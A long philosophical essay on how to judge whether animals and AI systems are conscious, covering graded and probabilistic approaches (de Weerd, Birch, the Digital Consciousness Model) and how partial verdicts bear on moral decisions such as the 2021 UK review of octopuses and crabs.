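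Someone could accept kind indeterminacy without going as far as Carruthers. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism*, think their own view need not make it indeterminate whether cats are conscious. "Conscious" may have several acceptable meanings, and cats may qualify on all of them, because they control their actions flexibly and are sensitive to their surroundings. It would then be definitely true that cats are conscious, even if it is not definite which meaning makes it true. Shrimps might qualify on some meanings and not others. So kind indeterminacy leads to widespread indeterminacy about animals only if the acceptable meanings include some very demanding ones, such as a neural property that only mammals have or a workspace that requires human language.

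### Whether incrementalism and rejectionism differ

The incrementalist and Carruthers can both accept every score in the table, which supports SelfAwarePatterns' suggestion that their positions differ only in wording. Carruthers was once a conservative, and on this reading he has kept the conservative's strict use of "conscious".

Brown and Papineau have a general account of disputes like this. When physicists discovered that heat is not a fluid, they concluded that "caloric", their name for the fluid, referred to nothing. When astronomers discovered that stars are not fixed to rotating spheres, they kept the word "star" and gave up the spheres. Brown and Papineau argue that nothing in the earlier use of either word forced these decisions, and that people who had decided the other way would not have disagreed with anyone about the world. They are discussing philosophers who say that consciousness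 does not exist and those who say that it is physical, but the point applies equally to incrementalists and rejectionists, provided that both are materialists who agree about all the similarities between a bee and a human.

The incrementalist and Carruthers would disagree about more than words if there were an extra property of the kind dualists believe in. The bee would then either have this property or lack it, and the incrementalist, who says it has some, might be right. Their disagreement would also be about more than words if Shea's proposal worked, because our concept of consciousness would then refer to one property. If that property came in degrees, the incrementalist would be right that the bee has a certain amount of it, and Carruthers would be wrong that nothing in our use of the concept extends to the bee.

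An incrementalist who can appeal to neither of these is in a weaker position. She says that the bee is 0.65 conscious because she has chosen ten features and weighted them equally. Carruthers would call this a stipulation, and his argument applies to a stipulated scale as much as to a stipulated dividing line. He could accept her table as a good description of the bee and reject only the claim that it measures consciousness.

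A rejectionist of Papineau's kind can still share some claims about consciousness with her. The frog and the monkey from the first section differ only in that the monkey has several systems the frog lacks, so if the frog is conscious, the monkey is too. This conditional holds wherever we put the boundary and however we weight the features, as long as nobody adds a feature on which the frog does better. A rejectionist can therefore accept it as definitely true even if there is no fact about whether the frog is conscious. No such conditional holds between the bee and the agent. With ten features and a cut-off of 0.6, the bee is conscious and the agent is not, but with three features and a cut-off of 0.7, the agent is conscious and the bee is not.

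## Turning partial matches into probabilities

The incrementalist and her colleague disagreed about the bee and the language-model agent because she listed three features of the human workspace and he listed ten. They could keep both lists and ask how probable it is that each system is conscious. The philosopher C. R. de Weerd proposed this kind of approach in 2024.

De Weerd thinks that Birch and Shevlin ask too much of a theory, because they assume that a theorist has to find the one correct description of the mechanism and use it to give a yes or no about each animal. A theorist could instead interpret the theory at several levels of specificity and turn each interpretation into a marker, a feature whose presence makes consciousness more probable. Markers closer to the full human mechanism normally raise the probability more, because an abstract marker is more likely to leave out something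 that matters.

De Weerd's example assumes that global workspace theory is true. A system with a broadcast structure like the full human one, where the systems receiving the broadcast include verbal report, planning, reasoning and decision-making, gets a 0.9 probability of being conscious. A system with only a simple structure for sharing information gets 0.2. The figures are illustrative, and de Weerd would also accept words such as "weak" and "strong", or a ranking from most to least likely.

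Some markers stand for conditions that a theory treats as necessary. Baars, for example, thought the messages in a workspace must be consistent. A theorist who is sure of this could assign a low probability of consciousness even to a system with the full human-like structure if its messages conflicted. Other researchers think a missing marker should never count against a system. When one scientist argued that fish feel no pain because they lack the brain structures involved in human pain, several critics replied that fish might produce pain with different structures. A theorist can sometimes avoid this objection by defining the mechanism by its function and looking for anything that performs that function. But the function might be necessary for consciousness in humans but not in fish, so de Weerd leaves the matter open.

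The approach is supposed to avoid the specificity problem because nobody has to choose a single level of description. De Weerd accuses conservatives and liberals of begging the question, since each side picks a level when we don't know which is right. This approach uses both descriptions as markers, giving the liberal's a low weight and the conservative's a high one. A theorist can then say something useful about whether a bee is conscious before anyone has found the correct level.

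### What the weights decide

Suppose two workspace theorists, Maria and Paul, consider three versions of their theory. On the liberal version, a system is conscious if it shares information throughout itself. The middle version also requires ignition and receiving systems for memory and planning. The strict version requires every receiving system that a healthy adult has, including those for verbal report and for thinking about other people's minds. Each theorist calculates the probability that a system is conscious by adding their credences in the versions whose requirements it meets. The numbers are invented.

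| | Maria | Paul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence that the liberal version is right | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Credence that the middle version is right | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Credence that the strict version is right | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability for a system that meets only the liberal version | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability for a system that meets the liberal and middle versions | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Probability for a system that meets all three | 1 | 1 |

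The computers that synchronise their clocks, Shevlin's counterexample to liberalism, meet only the liberal version. Maria thinks there is a 20% chance that they are conscious, and Paul thinks there is a 50% chance. A rat that met the first two versions would get 70% from Maria and 80% from Paul. They agree about every fact about the computers and the rat, but differ over how likely each level of specificity is to be the right one. The specificity problem was that we can't determine this from the human evidence. De Weerd is correct that Maria and Paul did not have to choose one level, but they did have to choose how to divide their confidence between the levels, and the probabilities follow from that choice.

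As with the similarity scores, changing the weights cannot reverse every comparison. The rat meets every version that the clocks meet, so it can never come out less likely to be conscious than they are. This holds only when each version adds requirements to the one before. The two measures of workspace size that separated the rat from the warehouse robot don't build on each other in this way, so which of the two came out more likely to be conscious would depend on the weights.

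A healthy human gets 1 in the table, whereas de Weerd gives only 0.9 to a system with the full human-like structure. The difference could reflect a worry that consciousness also depends on something no version mentions, such as being made of living cells.

Maria and Paul have also both assumed that global workspace theory is true, and de Weerd accepts that our confidence in any current theory should perhaps be low. Suppose they each give the theory a credence of 0.3 and are sure that the clocks are unconscious if it is false. Maria's probability that the clocks are conscious then falls to 0.06 and Paul's to 0.15. His is still two and a half times hers, although the disagreement now looks minor because both numbers are small.

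### Human evidence for the weights

De Weerd thinks that theorists can calibrate the weights most directly by studying people with brain injuries. If a woman has lost the ability to think about other people's mental states but still describes her own experiences as fully as anyone, the strict version must be wrong. Maria and Paul should then drop it and divide its credence proportionally between the other two.

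After this change, both are certain that the rat is conscious if the theory is true. But Maria now gives the clocks 0.29 and Paul gives them 0.63, so they disagree about the clocks slightly more than before. Evidence against the strictest version cannot help them choose between the looser ones. A more cautious defender of the strict version could drop only the requirement that the woman fails to meet and keep the requirement of verbal report, because a person who describes her experiences to us can't show that the ability to describe them is unnecessary. Birch's dilemma of demandingness therefore limits this method, which works best on the versions that matter least for animals and machines.

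De Weerd's second suggestion is to use experiments in which researchers infer what someone is experiencing from eye movements or brain activity, without asking for a report. Researchers can take similar measurements in animals. If they could read off the conscious experiences of a lizard that lacked most of the human mechanism, theorists would have a reason to put more weight on the abstract versions. But it is hard to establish that the experiences are conscious. In people, researchers can check eye movements against what the person says they see. A lizard can't report what it sees, so its eye movements may reveal which of two pictures is controlling its visual system, but not whether it experiences the picture. De Weerd mentions that scientists dispute these methods and does not take a side.

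Intuitions about particular cases might also help. De Weerd argues that a strongly counterintuitive result counts against the theory, not the method used to derive it. On this view, if Paul finds it absurd that the clocks have an even chance of being conscious, he should become less confident in global workspace theory. But he could instead keep the theory and move credence from the liberal version to the middle one until the clocks' probability of being conscious fell to 0.05, and the approach doesn't determine which he should do. If he moved credence for this reason, his weights would reflect his opinion about the clocks and so could not support it. Albantakis made a similar complaint about theorists who add a requirement only to exclude an unwelcome case.

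### Abilities that consciousness assists

The other source of evidence that de Weerd suggests is Birch's theory-light approach, which starts from what animals can do. Birch contrasts it with theory-neutral approaches such as the philosopher Michael Tye's, on which we may infer that an animal's behaviour has the same cause as ours if it behaves as we do in similar circumstances, unless we have reason to think otherwise. But a rat's severed spinal cord can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus, and so can a worm with 302 neurons. To decide whether this behaviour has a different cause from ours, we need some theory of which differences matter.

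Birch therefore makes one theoretical commitment, which he calls the facilitation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a cluster of cognitive abilities is easier to use on a stimulus when it is perceived consciously than when it is perceived unconsciously. Most theories of consciousness are compatible with this, but it excludes the view that conscious perception makes no difference to what we can do.

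Birch proposes three abilities for the cluster:

- Trace conditioning in its timed form, in which an animal learns how long the gap between two stimuli lasts.
- Rapid reversal learning. In one experiment, people saw arrowheads and then had to say on which side of the screen a target appeared. Those who consciously saw the arrowheads learned whether the target tended to appear where they pointed, and adapted within 100 trials when the researchers reversed the pattern. When a mask hid the arrowheads, they still nudged people's responses, but people did not adapt to the reversal.
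- Cross-modal learning, such as connecting a smell with a sight. The evidence here is the least secure, because one experiment suggests that people can connect a sound and a picture without being conscious of either. Some of its participants may, however, have heard the sound without recognising it as a word.

A sceptic can easily imagine any one of these abilities in an unconscious animal, so Birch looks for the whole cluster. He then wants researchers to test whether the abilities disappear together. Suppose they show a bee a coloured light followed so quickly by another that a human would miss the first. If the bee could no longer do any of the three kinds of learning with the first light but could still do simpler kinds, it would match the human pattern. This result would be evidence both that the procedure had made the bee's perception unconscious and that the abilities normally involve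 consciousness in bees. Birch compares the abilities to symptoms of a disease. The more of them a patient has, the stronger the evidence that she has the disease, though they do not guarantee it.

In 2020 the evidence about bees was incomplete. Honey bees had learned that sugar would arrive about five seconds after an odour, but there was no sign that they had learned the length of the gap. Bumblebees had learned to time gaps of 6, 12 and 36 seconds between two rewards, a slightly different task because the first stimulus was itself a reward. Bees quickly adjusted when two colours swapped meanings. Bumblebees that had found food at a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred visible cross-shaped patterns. Nobody had tested whether masking removed any of these abilities, and Birch sided with neither the defenders nor the critics of insect consciousness.

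The masking test would be considerably better than a checklist of abilities. But a mask might simply weaken the signal, in which case the harder kinds of learning might fail first even in a bee that never felt anything. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the mask disrupts an easy task inside the cluster but not a hard task outside it.

The specificity problem also arises for the abilities. Birch says that a bee must have each ability "of the right kind", and that researchers have not yet determined what the right kinds are. Human experiments can sometimes settle this. Experiments on trace conditioning, for example, suggest looking for the timed version in bees. A workspace theorist has no comparable way to decide how many receiving systems a fish needs. But the method doesn't help with machines. Someone could write a short program that had all three abilities and lost them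 together whenever its input became faint. Consciousness may be the best explanation for this pattern in a bee, but in the program we can explain it completely from the code.

### Letting theories and markers correct each other

In Shevlin's modest theoretical approach, a modified version of Birch's, researchers use a theory of consciousness and a set of markers to correct each other. If an animal had the whole cluster of abilities but lacked the mechanism in a well-supported theory, researchers might decide that the markers were unreliable in this case. They could also use the markers to help choose the theory's level of specificity. If the markers picked out bees as strong candidates for consciousness and a simple worm as a weak one, workspace theorists could look for a description of the workspace that included bees and excluded the worm.

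De Weerd adopts this idea but uses the markers to adjust the weights instead of selecting one level. Suppose that bees meet only the liberal version and then pass Birch's masking test. Suppose also that Maria and Paul agree that a conscious bee is four times as likely to pass as an unconscious one. Maria's probability that bees are conscious should then rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and Paul's from 0.5 to 0.8. If a conscious bee were forty times as likely to pass, their probabilities should rise to 0.91 and 0.98. Strong enough evidence can therefore make their original weights almost irrelevant. Of de Weerd's proposals, this one could do the most to resolve their disagreement.

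But the clocks also meet only the liberal version, so Maria's probability for them rises to 0.5 too, even though the experiment was about bees. She will want to add a version that bees meet and the clocks do not, perhaps one that requires learning, and will then have to decide how much weight to give it. The figure of four also needs justification. It depends on how closely the cluster is linked to consciousness in bees, and the evidence for that link comes from humans.

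When theories and markers conflict, researchers have to decide which to revise. If Maria is confident that consciousness requires ignition, and bees pass the masking test without it, she could doubt either the test or the theory. De Weerd defends revising theories and markers in light of each other by appealing to the philosopher Hasok Chang's work on the history of thermometry. On Chang's view, neither observations nor theories justify themselves, and scientists gradually improve both by using each to correct the other. Much of science works this way, but this is a reason for optimism only if theories and markers can go wrong independently. Workspace theory and Birch's cluster rely on the same kind of human experiment, so some of their agreement may come from shared evidence.

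### A 50% chance and half-consciousness

Maria's 0.7 for the rat is a partial belief, like the doctor's 30% for her unresponsive patient, whereas an incrementalist's 0.7 would be an amount of consciousness. The two are easy to confuse because both rise as a system matches more of the human mechanism. De Weerd interprets Dung and Newen's scores as levels of confidence, although they measure how strongly a feature is present.

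Suppose one species of crab has a 50% chance of being as conscious as we are and is otherwise not conscious at all, while another definitely has half as much consciousness as we do. If we learned everything relevant about both species, our 50% for the first would change to 0% or 100%, but the second would still have half as much consciousness as we do. Someone who boils a hundred crabs of the first species may be hurting all of them or none, since whatever makes one of them conscious presumably makes the others conscious too. A hundred crabs of the second species certainly have experiences. The expected amount of consciousness is the same in both groups, so we can't use it to work out whether any crab feels anything.

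The weights also assume that one of the versions is right. Carruthers denies this for systems unlike us. Suppose Maria gives his view a credence of 0.25 and reduces her other credences in proportion. There is then a 52.5% chance that the rat is conscious, a 22.5% chance that it is not and a 25% chance that the question has no answer. If she reported only the first figure, readers would probably take the remaining 47.5% as the chance that the rat is not conscious.

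### Probabilities for AI systems

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others published lists of indicators of consciousness for AI systems in 2023 and 2025. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) points out that this work assumes the right computations are enough for consciousness, which many people dispute. Newer assessments assign a probability to this assumption instead.

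*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* describes the most detailed attempt to turn partial matches into probabilities, a model from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The model combines 13 "stances", which include scientific theories and looser views, such as that a system is probably conscious if it seems like a person. Under each stance, some of 20 general features, such as attention or self-modelling, count as evidence. Researchers judge whether a system has those features from 206 more specific indicators. The team had to find numbers for each of these steps.

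| What needed a number | Where the number came from |
| --- | --- |
| The probability before any evidence | The team chose one in six for every system, partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see |
| The plausibility of each stance | Thirteen consciousness experts rated the stances from 0 to 10 |
| How strongly each feature counts on each stance | The team used published work and advice from specialists to choose from a nine-step scale, on which "strong support" means 8 to 1 and "overwhelming support" means 50 to 1 |
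| Whether a system has each indicator | Experts completed 16 surveys about language models, ten of them partial, and two about chickens; the team answered for humans and for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s |

The evidence then changes the starting probability of one in six, which is the same as odds of 1 to 5. For the leading language models of 2024, the combined evidence was 0.43 times as likely if they were conscious as if they were not. This reduces the odds to 0.43 to 5, a probability of about 8%. The probability was 49% for chickens, 85% for humans and 0.6% for ELIZA.

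The 8% figure for those models depends heavily on the starting probability, so the team does not claim it is the chance that they were conscious. If humans start at 50%, they finish at 95%. The team puts more trust in the order of the four systems, which stayed the same under every starting probability it tried. The order also stayed the same when the team replaced the nine steps of the scale with five, but the probability of human consciousness on the global workspace stance fell from about 0.8 to about 0.4. The size of the gap between chickens and language models is therefore not very reliable, because it depends on what number the team assigns to a word like "strong".

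The model treats consciousness as either present or absent. In a footnote, the team suggests that people who think consciousness comes in degrees could interpret the results as expected amounts. As the crab example shows, they still couldn't tell from a result of 49% whether chickens definitely have some consciousness.

For each stance, the team also had to choose a level of specificity by deciding how much of a feature a system needs before the feature counts as evidence. In its coarse version of global workspace theory, consciousness depends on competition for access followed by wide sharing, in any material. The team describes its choices as "middle-of-the-road", accepts that some readers will find the result for chickens too low, and suggests adding stricter and looser stances later. This would bring the model closer to de Weerd's proposal, and someone would have to decide how plausible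 the new stances were.

The model already contains one such pair. Recurrent processing theory holds that a perception becomes conscious when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. The model includes a "pure" version, on which feedback of any kind is enough, and a "perceptual" version based on the mammalian visual system. For the 2024 language models, the evidence raised the probability of consciousness on the pure version and lowered it on the perceptual one, though the first result reversed under one of the other starting probabilities. One expert rated the plausibility of the pure version at 2 out of 10 and the perceptual version at 7, while another gave them 8 and 6. These two experts are in the position of Maria and Paul. The average ratings, 3.2 and 3.9, hide their disagreement, which hardly affects the final figure because each version is only one of 13 stances.

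Chandaria and colleagues, including Shevlin, centre their model on five levels of description: a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as a living organism, and its relationship with its environment. Users estimate how likely each level is to be the one that matters for consciousness. The model combines these credences with evidence about the system to produce an overall probability that it is conscious. For current language models, the result ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the credences and on how users interpreted the evidence. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the model is to its assumptions and is not an estimate of the true probability.

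This applies de Weerd's proposal to the whole field instead of to one theory, and it makes people state a choice they might otherwise make without noticing. It does not tell them what the credences should be. They also still have to choose how specific to be within each level. The incrementalist's three features and most of her colleague's ten describe computations, so someone certain that computations are what matter would still have to decide which list the language-model agent must satisfy.

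## Deciding how to treat a being after a partial verdict

A government deciding whether cooks may boil crabs alive needs a yes or a no, but researchers may be able to tell it only that crabs resemble us in some respects, or that there is a 15% chance that they are conscious. To decide, the government also needs a view about why consciousness matters and how much it would give up to avoid hurting an animal that may feel nothing.

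### Indeterminate moral status

Suppose doctors discover that a patient they believed to be permanently unconscious is sometimes conscious. Her interest in food and water then seems to deserve more weight than before. Birch generalises from such cases. He gives higher priority to interests that register in a being's conscious experience, for example through pain when it is harmed, than to the interests of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious. He leaves open whether the interests of non-conscious beings count at all, and whether enough of them could outweigh those of one conscious being.

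On this principle, a little consciousness may make no moral difference. Birch considers an animal whose only experience is of slight brightness, which it finds neither good nor bad. He thinks this is plausibly not enough to give its interests extra weight. If an incrementalist showed that jellyfish had a little consciousness of this kind, that would not show that we owe them more than before.

Octopuses are different because they clearly have interests. In an experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook, octopuses groomed the spot where she had injected acid, and a local anaesthetic stopped the grooming. They also came to prefer a chamber where they had received the anaesthetic and to avoid one where they had received the acid. So they apparently represent the injury as bad. But people may be able to represent value unconsciously. In one experiment, larger sums of money motivated participants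 more, even when they did not consciously see the amounts. Whether the octopuses have the stronger moral claim therefore depends on whether they consciously feel the injury.

Papineau argues that nothing settles whether "conscious" refers to a neural property that only mammals have or to a functional property that octopuses may share. If he is right, there is no fact about whether the octopuses have the stronger claim, and the same goes for birds, fish and insects. Birch considers this much worse than ordinary vagueness. If consciousness depended on the neocortex, for example, there would have been borderline cases while the neocortex was evolving, but every living mammal definitely has one. Such vagueness might affect a few living species or none, whereas Papineau's indeterminacy affects most of the animals we farm, catch and eat.

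### Acting when there is no fact

Someone who can save either a hen or a rat from a burning barn has to decide what to do, even if there is no fact about whether hens are conscious. Birch considers four rules for making this decision. The table assumes that the rat, as a mammal, is definitely conscious and that the two animals are otherwise in the same position.

| How to treat animals whose consciousness is indeterminate | What this means in the barn |
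| --- | --- |
| As conscious or as non-conscious, provided that one decides the same way every time | She may ignore the hen, or give it the same weight as the rat |
| As conscious whenever they might suffer | The hen and the rat have equal claims |
| As conscious, but with definitely conscious animals always coming first | She should save the rat, even if she could save a thousand hens instead |
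| As conscious, but with more weight for definitely conscious animals | She should save the rat, unless there are enough hens to outweigh it |

Birch adapts the permissive rule in the first row from the philosopher Robert Williams. The rule might be acceptable if indeterminate cases were rare, but as things are, one arbitrary decision about hens would commit the person making it for life to a way of treating birds, fish, insects and perhaps robots. Giving the hen and the rat equal claims avoids this, but then it makes no difference that the rat is definitely conscious. If we could rescue only one of two beings from torture, and only one was definitely conscious, it seems we should rescue that one.

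The remaining rules favour beings with neurons like ours simply because their neurons are like ours. Birch shows why this is troubling by imagining a species of bird that evolves a capacity for ethical thought like ours. The birds form a concept of consciousness by reflecting on their own experiences. Their concept is indeterminate between the functional property and a neural property that only birds have, so by the same reasoning they could put the interests of humans last. The rule in the final row also needs a number for the extra weight, and Birch sees no way to choose one that isn't arbitrary.

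He thinks these are reasons to hope that Papineau's kind of materialism is false, but he does not reject it on these grounds, since that would be wishful thinking.

### Whether anything of moral weight is lost

Carruthers also thinks there is no fact about whether octopuses are conscious, but he says on The Brains Blog that this "doesn't matter in the slightest", because consciousness is not an extra property we could be failing to discover. He says the same about human infants, and adds that what matters is finding out what they can perceive and think.

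This argument is about what there is to know, and he does not discuss ethics in the post, but it suggests a reply to Birch. We can know that an injured octopus tends its wound and seeks relief, and we can ask directly how much those facts should matter to us. On this view, our obligations never depended on the missing fact about consciousness.

The case of infants gives this reply some support. Even if Carruthers is right that there is no determinate fact about whether newborn babies are conscious, hardly anyone would conclude that surgeons may operate on them without anaesthetic. Either our obligations to babies don't depend on such a fact, or there is one and Carruthers is wrong.

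If our obligations to a being don't depend on whether it is conscious, it is hard to say what they do depend on. A computer program that learns from rewards also represents some outcomes as better than others, and Birch points out that people usually think this gives its interests no moral significance. Carruthers could reply that an octopus resembles us in many more ways, but he would then have to say which resemblances matter morally and how many are enough. A workspace theorist faces the same choice when deciding how much of the human mechanism to require, but for Carruthers it would openly be a choice about what to value. Someone who thinks there is a real difference between feeling an injury and merely registering it will still want to know which the octopus does.

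### Wellbeing and the dimensions

Profiles are built on the assumption that an animal is conscious, so they don't settle whether it is. They may still be enough for some moral decisions, such as how to divide a zoo's budget between its lions and its aquarium, if the keepers already accept that both lions and fish have feelings. Dung (2023), in *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, uses Birch, Schnell and Clayton's five dimensions to assess each species' capacity for wellbeing, meaning the range between the best and the worst that an animal's life can go. He assumes that for most animals this capacity depends on what they can experience.

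Perceptual richness matters least. Dung imagines beings that spend their lives carefully watching their surroundings without moving or feeling anything good or bad. He is unsure whether their lives can go well or badly. But he thinks that if we had to choose between improving their lives and reducing pain or fear in other animals, we should almost always help the other animals. When deciding how to treat an elephant, we can therefore largely ignore its rich sense of smell, except where it makes pleasure or distress possible.

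Evaluation matters most, and its intensity matters more than its richness. But intensity is also the feature researchers find hardest to compare between species. The trade-off experiments do not help much, because an animal's choices depend on how strong its preferences are relative to each other. If all of one species' feelings were three times as strong as another's, the two might still make exactly the same choices.

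An animal's experience of time may also matter. Chickens can detect flicker at up to about 87 flashes a second, and tsetse flies at up to 145, both well above the human rate. If this means that chickens have more moments of experience in each minute, a minute of pain is longer for them than for us. Dung accepts that flicker detection is only a rough guide to how animals experience time. Memory and foresight could make an animal's life worse by letting it relive a frightening event or dread the next one. They could also help, because the animal may know that a pain will soon end.

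A higher position on the other two dimensions, self-awareness and unity, has no clear moral significance. Harm might feel worse to an animal that is aware of it as happening to itself, but an animal with no self-awareness would still be badly off if it were in agony. Dung sees no particular reason why a unified experience should feel better or worse than a disunified one. The exception is an animal so divided that it contains several subjects. If an octopus's arms each had their own experiences, we might have to add up the wellbeing of all the subjects, and the octopus could then have more at stake than a unified animal of similar abilities.

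A richer profile therefore need not mean a stronger moral claim. A species with detailed vision, a unified perspective and a sophisticated sense of self might have only mild feelings, while one with a much simpler profile might suffer intensely. Dung thinks there is a non-negligible chance that some animals have as great a capacity for wellbeing as humans, or a greater one. (Someone could accept this and still favour humans, since some philosophers think that the same amount of wellbeing counts for more in some species than in others.)

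### The UK review of octopuses and crabs

In 2021, the UK government had to decide which invertebrates to include in a new law on animal sentience. It had commissioned a review of two groups, the cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and the decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, crayfish, prawns and shrimps). Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, defined sentience as the capacity to have feelings. They assessed over 300 studies against eight criteria:

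1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that detect damaging stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to these regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own brain chemicals change its response to harm, as they would if it felt pain.
5. It weighs threats against rewards.
6. It protects an injury flexibly, for example by tending the wound.
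7. It learns to associate harm with something else, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it values painkillers or anaesthetics.

For each criterion, the team stated how confident it was that a group of animals met it. "Very high" confidence meant no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" meant that the team was convinced but some doubt remained. "Medium" reflected concerns about the reliability of the evidence. "Low" and "very low" meant that there was little or only poor evidence either way, so these ratings did not imply that the animals probably failed the criterion. The team then counted the criteria that each group met with high or very high confidence and converted the count into a grade.

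| Group | Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Anomuran crabs, such as hermit crabs | 3 | Substantial |
| Astacid lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Unknown |

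The team had to choose how specific to make the criteria themselves. It revised an influential 1991 list that required receptors for opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine. An invertebrate's brain might regulate pain with other chemicals, so the new fourth criterion covers any that have the right effect. The team made the behavioural criteria more demanding, because the old list counted any response that was functionally similar to a human's, and some human responses, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove, are reflexes that happen before we feel pain.

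The team defended the result by noting that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish would not convincingly meet any. This is a sensible check, but many different lists of criteria would pass it and could still give different results for intermediate cases such as crabs.

Counting the criteria also gives them equal weight. The team declined to assign numerical weights because they would be partly arbitrary, but it acknowledged that the eighth criterion is compelling evidence and that an animal without feelings could easily meet the first. In the foreword, Nicola Clayton wonders whether the fourth and eighth belong together, since both concern painkillers. If the team had merged them, octopuses would have met six criteria instead of seven, and their grade would have dropped from "very strong" to "strong" under the same cut-offs.

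The team recommended protecting all cephalopods and all decapods, including nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, mainly because the number of criteria a group met depended partly on how much scientists had studied it. Whenever a group did not meet a criterion, the reason was a lack of evidence, and the team was never confident that the group had failed it. The law already protects every vertebrate, although much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats. A law that covered crabs but not lobsters would also confuse people.

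Deciding protection species by species would leave most of the roughly 15,000 decapod species unprotected, because nobody has studied them. This is a good reason to generalise from the studied species to a larger group, but it does not determine how large that group should be. Between 1993 and 2012, UK law on animal experiments protected one species of octopus and no other cephalopod. Someone could instead generalise from octopuses to all molluscs, including snails and mussels. The choice of group depends partly on biology, because closely related animals are more likely to share a capacity for feeling, and partly on what makes a workable law.

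LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports that the government confirmed on 19 November 2021 that the bill would cover all decapods and cephalopods. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 applies to non-human vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods. An octopus that meets seven criteria and a shrimp that meets one have the same status under the Act. It set up a committee to report on whether ministers consider how their policies affect these animals' welfare. The Act did not itself ban any way of killing them, although the review had recommended a ban on boiling decapods alive without effective stunning wherever a more humane method is available.

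### Three rules for acting

The simplest way to act on graded evidence is to protect every animal that passes a fixed threshold. Dung summarises a low threshold that Birch proposed in 2017. Under this proposal, the law should protect all animals in a biological order if there is credible evidence of at least one indicator of good or bad feelings in one species of that order.

If a government required seven criteria, it would protect only octopuses among the ten groups in the review. Requiring five would add true crabs, and requiring three would bring the total to six groups. Only a threshold of one would include all ten. The choice of threshold is mainly a question of value, because it depends on how much worse it is to boil a crab that can feel pain than to protect one that can't. Which criteria belong on the list is a question of fact, because it depends on which abilities go with feeling.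 The specificity problem affects this second question, so lowering the threshold doesn't remove it.

A threshold doesn't help the zookeepers, because both lions and fish pass it. They could instead protect animals in proportion to their profiles, giving more protection to those with more at stake. Such decisions are common and can go badly wrong. If a campaign persuades people to eat chicken and fish instead of beef, farmers must raise many more animals to supply the same calories. Dung estimates that this change would probably increase total suffering unless a chicken's or a fish's capacity for wellbeing is much less than a tenth of a cow's.

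To follow this rule, we would need to know how intense the animals' feelings are, which is a question of fact. We would also have to decide how many mild pains are as bad as one severe pain, which is a question of value. And we would need to set a minimum level of sophistication for trade-offs, to exclude things like the heating controller, which makes trade-offs but presumably feels nothing. Where to set that minimum is the specificity problem again, and it's a question of fact unless Carruthers or Papineau is right.

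The third possibility is to take precautions in proportion to the probability that an animal is conscious. Suppose that stunning a crab before boiling it costs 10p, and that we would pay up to £1 to stun it if we were certain it could suffer. If there is a 15% chance that it can, we should pay up to 15p, so we should stun it, but at 6% we should pay no more than 6p, so we should not. The amount we are willing to pay rises smoothly with the probability, but the cook either stuns the crab or doesn't, so there is a cut-off at 10%.

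The cut-off depends on a judgement of value, the £1 someone would pay to spare a crab that could certainly suffer, while the probability depends partly on the level of specificity. Maria and Paul, the two workspace theorists from the previous section, gave 6% and 15% to systems that share information throughout but meet no stricter version of the theory. If crabs were like this, Paul would stun them and Maria would not. If both would pay £2 instead, the cut-off would fall to 5% and both would stun the crab. If they would pay only 50p, neither would stun it. They would still disagree about specificity, but this would affect what they did only when the cut-off fell between their two probabilities.

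An advantage of using probabilities is that we may not need to settle the level of specificity before acting when the stakes are high and precautions are easy to take. But a tiny probability of suffering, multiplied by trillions of farmed insects or trillions of copies of a program, may outweigh almost everything else we care about. Some people will want to ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, but we can't determine that threshold from facts about insects or programs.

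Probabilities also leave open Birch's question about cases in which there is no fact about whether an animal is conscious. After taking Carruthers's view seriously, Maria thought there was a 52.5% chance that rats are conscious and a 25% chance that the question has no answer. For practical purposes, she could ignore the 25% and use 52.5%, or treat indeterminate cases as conscious and use 77.5%. If she gave indeterminate cases half the weight of definite ones, she would use 65%. Learning more about rats would not help her choose among these figures, because they differ only in how much an animal matters in indeterminate cases.
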